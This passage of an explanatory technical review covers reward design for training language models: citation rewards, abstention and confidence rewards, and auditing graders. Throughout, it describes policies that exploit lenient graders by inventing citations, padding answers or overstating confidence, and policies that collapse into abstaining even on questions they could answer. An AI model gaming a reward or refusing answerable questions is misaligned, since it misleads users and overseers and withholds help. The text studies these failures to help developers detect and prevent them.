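During reinforcement learning, citation precision on a set of questions about scientific literature rose from 65.3 to 90.5 out of 100, and citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4 for precision and 43.1 for recall on the same test. Precision measures how well the sources support the claims, and recall measures how many claims have adequate sources, so an agent could score well on both while citing only one side.

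It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. The researchers switched it off after 650 training steps because it had stopped adding to performance and its many judge calls slowed training. They also compared continuing from that point to step 1,300 with and without it. The average score across four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. But both versions had already trained on it for 650 steps, and the comparison doesn't include a separate score for citation quality.

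In the main run, citation performance eventually dropped, and the researchers switched the reward back on at step 3,350 and kept it on until training ended at step 4,000. A developer who turns off a citation reward to save money should therefore keep measuring citations.

A loose definition of support can also inflate results. In a separate test on genetic diseases, the researchers measured how often sources supported the claims that cited them. Under the judge's prompt, a source with only its title available counted as support if the title suggested that it was relevant. A title such as "Effects of a herbal extract on sleep" would pass whatever the trial found.

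### Invented sources

DR Tulu's first check is easy because a program can look up each identifier in a list of retrieved snippets. A model that cites from memory can invent a reference, and a grader that only checks whether references are present would reward the invention. Naboulsi (2026) investigated whether such rewards explain why models fabricate citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the predictions and analyses before collecting any answers.

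The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure works, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi tested three families of open models on these questions, each at four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final release.

Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one encouraged the model to admit uncertainty, and one asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources. A program searched databases for the cited works, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm.

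Naboulsi later added three models. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation. Answers with no citations count as having none fabricated.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, original twelve | 9.04% | 0.77% |
| Post-trained models, original twelve | 34.18% | 73.70% |
| Base models, all fifteen | 11.87% | 10.08% |
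| Post-trained models, all fifteen | 35.16% | 74.91% |

Among the original twelve, asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. With all fifteen, the difference was 41.5 points.

These figures include a correction. The registered procedure counted a citation as real if the databases seemed to confirm it, but this was right for only 12 of 20 such citations checked by hand. Naboulsi therefore had the language model review 6,852 more. Without the correction, the differences are still large, at 33.5 and 28.9 points.

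The original three base models mostly stopped citing anything when asked for sources, so their low fabrication rates don't show that they were careful. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model added later, did cite sources, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's.

Post-trained models fabricated about 28 points less often when asked for a long answer than when asked for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the rise in fabrication. The number of citations explains part of it, because an answer counts as fabricated if even one of its citations is. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect became much smaller but did not disappear.

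### Whether a reward caused the fabrication

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works. A real citation exists for these questions, but the model probably hasn't memorised it, so it must either invent one or decline to give one. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. But it also rose for well-known works, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

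The original twelve models gave the study only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The study therefore no longer provides the evidence that Naboulsi had hoped would distinguish an effect of incentives from a general increase. A reward could still be the cause, because a grader that never looks up sources would reward invented ones on any subject.

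The timing also counts against a simple explanation based on reward. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds of fabrication in the original twelve models were about 10 times those of the base models. They were about 17 times as high after preference training, and remained at about that level after the final stage. Much of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models were imitating example answers and received no reward. They could have learned then that good answers contain citations, without learning how to find real ones.

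To test whether a careless grader would prefer the post-trained models, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the publication names looked. It had no information about whether the sources existed. On a model family not used in its training, it rated the final release's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of comparisons.

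The preference almost vanished, falling to 51.6%, when both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewarded the number of citations. The data support that, but they are weaker evidence on whether plausible details would also fool a grader. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. The preference model was also trained on a mixture of base and post-trained answers, and apparently learned to tell them apart. It therefore illustrates what a bad reward could do, but isn't evidence about the rewards that developers used.

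The study concludes that rewards may lead models to cite sources they don't have, but that this is not proven. Post-trained models may instead be better at following instructions, including instructions to cite such sources. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

The exact fabrication rates are also uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, which Naboulsi alone labelled, the full procedure caught 78% of those labelled as fabricated, and about a fifth of its fabrication verdicts were wrong.

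Whatever the cause, a reward that counts citations without looking them up would reward the behaviour that Naboulsi measured. A lookup takes little work if the policy can cite only what it has retrieved. The other checks are still needed with retrieval, since Naboulsi cites earlier research in which legal tools that searched a case database still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### One-sided answers from research agents

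Audits of finished products suggest that the fourth check matters in practice. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested public search engines and research agents on contested issues. Deep-research modes gave one-sided answers 54.7% to 94.8% of the time, depending on the product. In one example, GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers whether the question was framed for or against a position.

Listing many sources didn't prevent this. Gemini's deep-research mode left 14.5% of its listed sources uncited, and only about a third of its sources were necessary. However, one-sidedness is only an indirect measure of selective citation, since an answer can also be one-sided because of its wording or because the evidence favours one side.

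*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) looks at how an agent ends up reading a biased selection of documents. What the agent finds early affects what it searches for later, which documents it opens and when it stops. Every citation in the final report may be correct even if the documents the agent read were unrepresentative.

The paper proposes a correction that uses a record of how likely the agent was to open each document. The five trials of the herbal extract illustrate the basic idea. Suppose the agent had an 80% chance of opening the favourable trial and a 20% chance of opening each of the others, and it read the favourable trial and one unfavourable one. Half of what it read was favourable. Weighting each trial it read by one divided by the chance of opening that trial gives the favourable one a weight of 1.25 and the unfavourable one a weight of 5. The favourable share is then 1.25 /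 6.25, or 20%, which matches the one favourable trial in five.

The full method also predicts which way each unread document points. On questions from systematic reviews of medical research, its estimate of the overall direction of the evidence had 9.2% less error than a simple average of the documents the agent had read. On recorded searches by a public research agent, it had 60.1% less error. Error here is the distance from the average of all the candidate documents, so the method can't correct for studies missing from that set.

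None of these studies shows that training caused the selectivity. *DeepTRACE* measured finished products without comparing them with versions from before training. The process described in *Search Shapes Conclusions* could occur in an agent that had never trained on a citation reward. DR Tulu's comparison with and without the reward comes closest to the right experiment, but it did not measure selectivity. Wen and colleagues saw a model pick out misleading fragments of a passage after training on human approval, but the task was different and the setup is disputed. A direct test would train two copies of an agent, only one with a citation reward, and count how often each left out contrary studies it had retrieved.

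### Rewarding a fair selection

*Search Shapes Conclusions* uses its correction to audit reports, but a developer could try to turn the same comparison into a reward. The grader would estimate which way the evidence points overall and deduct points if the cited sources gave a different impression. It would need documents from searches the policy didn't control, because otherwise the policy could bias those documents as well as the sources it read. It would also have to consider the quality of the evidence, since one large, careful trial can outweigh four small, poor ones.

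The GopherCite and WebGPT teams both suggested debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the answer. Wu and colleagues trained a similar critic to name a likely false claim, but the second model in a debate would name an important source that the answer had omitted. For the herbal extract, it would only have to find one of the four unfavourable trials to show that the answer had left out evidence.

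Such a critic would need a strict validator. If the critic were rewarded for finding any contrary source, it would learn to find weak or fringe ones, and the policy would learn to include them as protection against the critic. The validator would have to decide whether the omitted source should change the reader's conclusion, which is much harder than deciding whether a snippet supports a sentence.

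## Paying for abstention and stated confidence

Under most rewards, a policy that guesses wrong scores no lower than one that answers "I don't know". A developer can penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know", or have the policy state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. Both methods are meant to make the policy's behavior depend on its chance of being right. But training only provides evidence about the chance that the grader will accept an answer, so a lenient grader undermines both.

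### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

If a correct answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

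The remedy is to charge for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

This is better than abstaining only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1 the policy should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and at λ = 3 when it is more than 75% sure. In the chess biography from an earlier section, the guess that the player won her title in 1987 had a 60% chance of being right. Stating the year would earn 0.2 on average at λ = 1 but lose 0.6 on average at λ = 3.

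Kalai and colleagues start from a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty for an error to t/(1 − t). Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3, so a developer should use the formula. They also want each question to state its threshold, because the right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, and no single model can do best under every penalty if the threshold is hidden. They proposed this scoring for tests, but other researchers soon used it as a training reward.

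### TruthRL's three-way reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with λ = 1, so a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

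| Setting | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved documents | None (original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| With retrieved documents | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| With retrieved documents | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
| From memory | None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
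| From memory | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| From memory | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. With retrieved documents, the three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by about 8 points compared with the two-way reward, but lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 points. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

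Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 works best. They judged this by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when abstaining scores 0. The ranking changes on CRAG if each wrong answer subtracts three points instead of one. An abstention reward of 0 gave 56.6% correct and 19.4% wrong answers, for a score of −1.6 per 100 questions, while +0.5 gave 50.5% correct and 15.8% wrong, for a score of +3.1. A developer therefore has to decide how heavily to weigh errors before comparing abstention rewards.

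### How training can end in constant abstention

Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a hard question, six of them wrong and two of them abstentions. At λ = 1 the average reward is −0.75, so each abstention scores 0.75 above average and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The update makes abstaining more likely. Once all eight responses are abstentions, every reward and every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing more from the question.

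On easy questions, training discourages abstention because it earns less than the correct answers sampled for the same question. But the policy uses the same weights for every question, so learning to abstain on hard ones can make it abstain on easy ones too. Abstaining is also easy to learn because the policy can always do it successfully and no grader has to check it.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, most groups with at least one abstention and one attempted answer had no correct answer, so most of these groups reinforced abstaining. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the three-way reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy fell early at every batch size tested. At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. They call this the "abstention trap".

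A policy's risk depends on its accuracy as well as on the reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, while correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers earned −1. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the policy's accuracy is (1 + *a*)/2. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5% correctly.

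| Payment for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped when the break-even point rose above its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy stayed above the break-even point at every setting, though only slightly at the highest abstention reward, and it never collapsed. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the pattern suggests an easy check. Before training, a developer can compare the policy's accuracy on the training questions with λ/(1 + λ).

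A model can also fail in the opposite way, by never abstaining. On mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, and never after training with a reward of −0.25 for that answer. Jha and colleagues think the model abstained too rarely for training to reinforce it. Training it first on examples of abstention fixed this, but the model then gave many fewer correct answers.

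### Why the reward curve hides the collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, published a mathematical analysis of the collapse in August. Let *P* be the probability that the policy answers a question at all. The reward's influence on the decision to answer is proportional to

P(1 − P) × expected gain from answering.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Training therefore does almost nothing to make a policy that has nearly stopped answering start again, even on questions it could answer correctly.

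Developers often try to prevent this sort of change by penalizing drift from the original model. But the gradient of the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty contains the same factor P(1 − P) as the reward's gradient, so the two shrink together.

In this analysis, a collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose reward on average, the policy's decisions about whether to answer must be linked across questions, and the policy must make those decisions during training. The first condition often holds for obscure facts. Most frontier models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge that uses λ = 1.

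The training reward can rise even as a policy learns to abstain on every question. Suppose a policy would get 90% of the easy half of its questions right and 10% of the hard half, and λ = 3. Answering everything earns −1 on average, answering only the easy half earns 0.3, and abstaining on everything earns 0. As the policy stops answering, its average reward rises from −1 to 0, which would look like steady improvement to a developer who tracked only the reward. Plotting the share of questions answered would reveal the problem.

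To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model got right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the drop on the easy ones.

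A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, kept refusing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the questions. This was a single run, and few developers would train that long in the hope of a recovery. The setup was also artificial, because the models had to use their first token to choose whether to answer or refuse, and the researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose reward.

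TruthRL's success is consistent with this analysis. With retrieved documents, the original Llama model already got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong, so answering everything didn't lose reward at λ = 1. But being wrong more often than right doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to abstain on every question. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong more often than right when it answered CRAG questions from memory, and after TruthRL training it abstained on 66% of them.

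GRPO also distorts the penalty. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the lone answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. When answers are this rare, the policy in effect trains with λ = 1. A developer who chose λ = 3 to discourage answers below 75% confidence would then encourage those between 50% and 75%. Leaving out the division restores the chosen penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse.

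### Paying more for abstention on harder questions

The adaptive reward from Gao and colleagues scores abstention according to whether the policy can currently answer the question. If at least one answer in the group is correct, correct answers receive 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both receive −1. If none is correct, abstentions receive 1 and wrong answers −1. To keep the policy from abstaining too soon, half of the training questions in the first stage use an ordinary reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. The second stage uses the adaptive reward throughout.

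Mixing the two rewards in the first stage matters. With the ordinary reward alone, the policy stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce and the policy never started again. With the adaptive reward alone, it answered fewer questions correctly than before training. The table shows results for Natural Questions.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
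|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (original model) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (original model) | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed three-way | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

The adaptive reward clearly preserved more correct answers. It also allowed more wrong ones, because a question counts as known if a single sampled answer is right, even if the policy usually gets it wrong. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, the adaptive reward is slightly better for Llama (26.0 against 23.4 points per 100 questions) but worse for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). Gao and colleagues rank it first on both because they use a reliability score from earlier research that is more favorable to models that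 answer more often.

The fixed reward also affected tasks other than factual questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% as the model began to abstain on 28.1% of the problems. With the adaptive reward, accuracy was 62.5%.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a smaller adjustment, with a smaller effect. It kept the fixed three-way reward but raised the advantage of abstaining when most attempted answers in the group were wrong, and lowered it when most were right. With Llama, this improved abstention on 17 of 31 datasets, and each result came from one training run.

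Search agents have another reason to abstain too early, because refusing takes much less work than searching. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When the reward for abstaining was only 0.05, an agent trained from scratch abstained 99.9% of the time. To maximize its expected reward, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, and an agent given no reward for abstaining eventually got 49% of questions right. The agent probably gave up before it had learned to search well enough to reach 5%. Agents that had first imitated successful searches did not fall into abstaining almost every time, even when the reward for it was 0.8.

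The adaptive payment for these agents is based on

1 − p^γ,

where *p* is the success rate of an earlier version of the agent on that question, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, abstaining pays more than answering if *p* is below 50%. At γ = 0.2, the break-even point falls to about 25%. The payment also drops when the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch, which is meant to stop a collapse before it becomes complete.

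With γ = 0.2, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Both results were better than those from a fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining, which gave 64.9% and 48.8%. The advantage was less clear for more cautious agents. Setting γ = 1 gave 73.8% and 45.8%, while a fixed reward of 0.6 gave 75.0% and 43.8%. Estimating *p* also requires training and running another agent first.

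### Rewarding stated confidence

A policy could instead answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy write a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. The table shows what the reward pays for the 60% guess about 1987.

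| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To see why the truthful number always wins, let *p* be the answer's chance of being right. The average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q = p. The average reward for a truthful policy is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward increases with p, so the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

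The logarithmic score also makes truthful confidence optimal, but it lacks this second property because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, a guess with a truthful 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The policy would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, from which they sometimes removed the necessary evidence. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. The last two columns cover six other question sets.

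| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term made the policy far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. But a policy can have a low calibration error without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a policy that gave every answer 62% confidence would have a calibration error near zero and an average squared error of about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained policy. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained policy gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its confidence carries some information about single answers, but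 less than its calibration error of 0.03 might suggest. On unfamiliar question sets, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

### Abstaining only after training

Developers can also use stated confidence to avoid the abstention trap. Che and colleagues recommend that the policy answer every question during training and report its confidence in each answer. After training, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The policy can't learn to stop answering because it has no option to abstain during training, and the developer can change the threshold without retraining.

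They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the squared error. With the squared error alone, a policy could raise its score by making bad answers worse. A policy that states its confidence truthfully has an average penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the answer's chance of being right. This penalty is 0.24 when p is 40% but only 0.09 when p is 10%. With equal weights, as in the reward from Damani and colleagues, improving an answer always raises the average reward, but only slightly if the answer is very unlikely to be right. Going from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01, compared with 0.11 if correctness has a weight of 2.

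With that weight of 2 and the question mixture that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers confident enough to pass the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activations. They did not test whether confidence the model states in words would work as well.

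### Confidence targets set by the user

Some developers want the model itself to decide when to abstain, based on the level of caution the user requests. For example, the prompt might say that at least 90% of attempted answers should be correct. Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method, trained a model with a randomly chosen target t in each prompt and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. The trained model did not adjust its behavior to the target.

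*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explained the failure in October. Most GRPO groups contain only one or two different rewards, such as those for a wrong answer and an abstention. If there are two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9, so the policy can't learn that the target matters. Without the division, the size of the penalty affects the update, but the penalty reaches 99 at a target of 99%, so a few such questions can dominate.

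They left out the division and multiplied all rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b. This shrinks the largest penalties without changing when answering is better than abstaining, because every reward for the question is multiplied by the same positive number. During training, *b* rises gradually from 0 to 1. At a target of 90%, the rewards for a correct answer and an error are 1 and −9 at the start, and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. With *b* fixed at 0, abstention rates fluctuated sharply, and with *b* fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish between the targets.

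Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the resulting Qwen3-4B model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The average accuracy of its attempted answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the 90% target.

Most of the shortfall came from obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the accuracy targets averaged 45% and the larger 30-billion-parameter model missed them by an average of 37 points, which implies that only about 9% of its attempted answers were correct. When it had to answer everything, it got 8% right. It made fewer errors because it abstained more, but whether it abstained had little to do with whether its answer was right. It came much closer to its targets on mathematics and science questions. He and colleagues trained it only on mathematics and HotpotQA, so training on obscure facts might help, but no reward can teach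 a model to recognise its correct answers if nothing inside it distinguishes them.

The researchers also compared this method with the confidence reward from Damani and colleagues, withholding answers whose stated confidence was below the target. The two methods made similar trade-offs between errors and questions answered. The confidence-trained policy offered coarser control because it output confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. Developers who want to keep thresholds outside the model lose little by using stated confidence.

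### What a fallible grader does to abstention

The rule for abstaining assumes that the grader recognises every error. Suppose instead that it accepts all correct answers and a fraction *f* of wrong ones. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has a probability of being accepted of

a = p + (1 − p)f.

The policy earns reward for acceptance, so it gains by answering whenever *a*, rather than *p*, is above λ/(1 + λ). Writing *t* for that threshold and solving for *p* gives

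p > (t − f) / (1 − f).

| Wrong answers accepted | Answering pays above, λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once *f* reaches λ/(1 + λ), abstaining never scores higher than guessing. At λ = 1, if the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, guessing is as attractive as it was under right-or-wrong scoring.

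A developer who knows *f* can compensate with a larger penalty. For the policy to answer only when it is more than 50% confident, λ has to be 3 if the grader accepts half of the wrong answers and 19 if it accepts 90%. But *f* can rise during training. In one of Zhou's runs with a reference-free judge, it rose from 65% to 91%. With λ = 3, the confidence threshold for answering would have been 29% when *f* was 65%, and there would have been no threshold when *f* was 91%, so the policy would have done best by always answering.

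Adaptive rewards can be even more sensitive to grader errors. The reward from Gao and colleagues treats a question as known if the grader accepts at least one answer in the group. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader has an independent 10% chance of accepting each, it accepts at least one 57% of the time. In those cases the reward penalises abstaining on a question the policy can't answer.

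Graders that are too strict cause the opposite problem. If a grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects a fraction *n* of correct ones, even a policy that is certain of its answer should abstain when 1 − n is below λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, it should abstain if the grader accepts 86% of correct answers, the low end of the average range Gupta and Joshi found for rule-based mathematics checkers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based one, the policy answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. They did not measure the rule's errors, but a rule that rejects correct answers for their wording would produce this result.

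### What a fallible grader does to confidence

The same substitution changes the confidence reward. Since the grader decides whether *c* is 1 or 0, the policy maximizes its reward by stating the probability of acceptance, *a*, as its confidence. In the first section's example, the policy was right 20% of the time, and the grader accepted every correct answer and 90% of the wrong ones, which is 92% of all answers. That policy maximizes its reward by stating 92% confidence, which overstates its accuracy by 72 points, the same as the judge–truth gap. If the developer measures calibration with the same grader, the policy will look perfectly calibrated. A rule that withholds answers below 90% confidence would withhold none of this policy's answers.

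In principle a developer could convert the stated number back into a probability of being right with

p = (a − f) / (1 − f).

For a stated confidence of 92% and an *f* of 90%, this gives the correct 20%. But if the developer estimates *f* at 88% when it is actually 90%, the formula gives 33%, and an estimate of 91% gives 11%. A safer method is to record how often the policy is right at each level of stated confidence on a sample of questions with known answers, though the results apply only to similar questions.

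Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, and warn that a judge that credits hedged text would weaken the incentive to state confidence truthfully. The published successes mostly stay within similar limits. TruthRL, the adaptive rewards and the confidence rewards all used questions with reference answers, which keep *f* low. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Correct answers in different words were therefore marked wrong, and their policy may have learned to slightly understate its accuracy as a result.

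### Abstaining within a long answer

A policy writing a biography has to choose whether to assert each claim, and it usually abstains by leaving the claim out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes for the whole answer suits long text poorly. An all-or-nothing reward also has the drawback that a complete refusal always passes.

The penalty rule also applies to single claims. Kang and colleagues' biography reward is the same rule with λ = 1.5. It reduced false facts, which is some evidence that the approach works for long answers, though they used a learned reward model and an old 7-billion-parameter policy.

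The confidence reward needs more adjustment. If the grader applied the reward from Damani and colleagues to each claim and added up the results, a policy that stated its confidence truthfully would gain p² on average from each claim with probability p of being true. Even a claim with a 10% chance of being true would add 0.01, so the policy could raise its reward by padding its answers with wild guesses. Subtracting 0.25 per claim would make only claims with a better than 50% chance worth including. It would not ensure that those claims were relevant, and a check that accepts false claims would still distort the stated confidence, as it does for short answers.

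## Auditing the reward before and during training

A penalty for wrong answers works as intended only if the developer knows how many wrong answers the grader accepts, and that number can change during training. Rewards based on claims, citations or rubrics depend on their graders in the same way. A developer therefore has to measure the grader's errors before training and keep checking its scores against better evidence throughout.

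### Why the training log is not enough

An auditor looking for exploitation can't tell from a training log alone whether the grader has accepted wrong answers, even though the log contains every question, answer and reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose every answer a grader accepts is correct in one case, while a tenth of the answers it accepts are false in another. The grader gives the same rewards in both cases, so the policy learns the same things and the logs look the same, however much detail they record.

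The proof assumes that the grader's verdicts are the only information about correctness. Someone who reads the answers and spots a false date adds outside information, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. When they used labels from audits of some accepted answers to correct the training updates, wrong answers that the grader accepted became rarer and correct answers became more common.

Suppose a grader accepts 50% of a policy's answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%. The reward has risen by 10 points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 45% to 42%. The developer can see the higher reward in the log but needs outside labels to detect the drop in correct answers.

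### Probing the grader before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that needs no policy. The developer prepares several answers of known quality to the same question, has the grader score them, and computes two numbers. Selection error is how often the grader prefers the worse of two answers, with ties counting as half an error. The signed gap is the grader's average score minus the average true score, so it is positive for an optimistic grader and negative for a pessimistic one.

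Here is an invented example with four biographies of the same chess player.

| Biography | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and specific | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Accurate but incomplete | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Padded with true but irrelevant facts | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Fluent, with several false dates | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Four biographies make six pairs. The grader wrongly scores the padded biography above both accurate ones and gives the incomplete biography the same score as the false one. Counting the tie as half an error gives 2.5 errors in six pairs, for a selection error of 0.42. The signed gap is +0.225.

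Selection error matters more than the size of the gap because GRPO compares answers with one another. A grader that scored every answer 0.3 too high would have a large gap but no selection error, and it would give the same advantages as a perfect grader.

For a factuality reward, a developer could take questions with known answers and introduce one flaw at a time into those answers: a wrong date, a vague sentence in place of a specific one, irrelevant padding, or a missing contrary source. The tests of judges from earlier sections (matching against references, reformatting and hiding the policy's answer) belong in this step too. Reporting selection error separately for each flaw is useful because a grader that catches every wrong date may still reward padding.

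*Where the Verifier Fails* describes how to make some of these probes for mathematics by rewriting answers known to be right. The grader has certainly made a mistake if it rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning or accepts one that changes it, so neither test needs a person or a stronger model to judge the result. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

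### Four outcomes of training

To test whether the audit predicts anything, Arunkumar and colleagues needed a task whose true reward a program can compute. They used access rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests based on features such as the user's role and the data involved. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all. The policy receives a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences.

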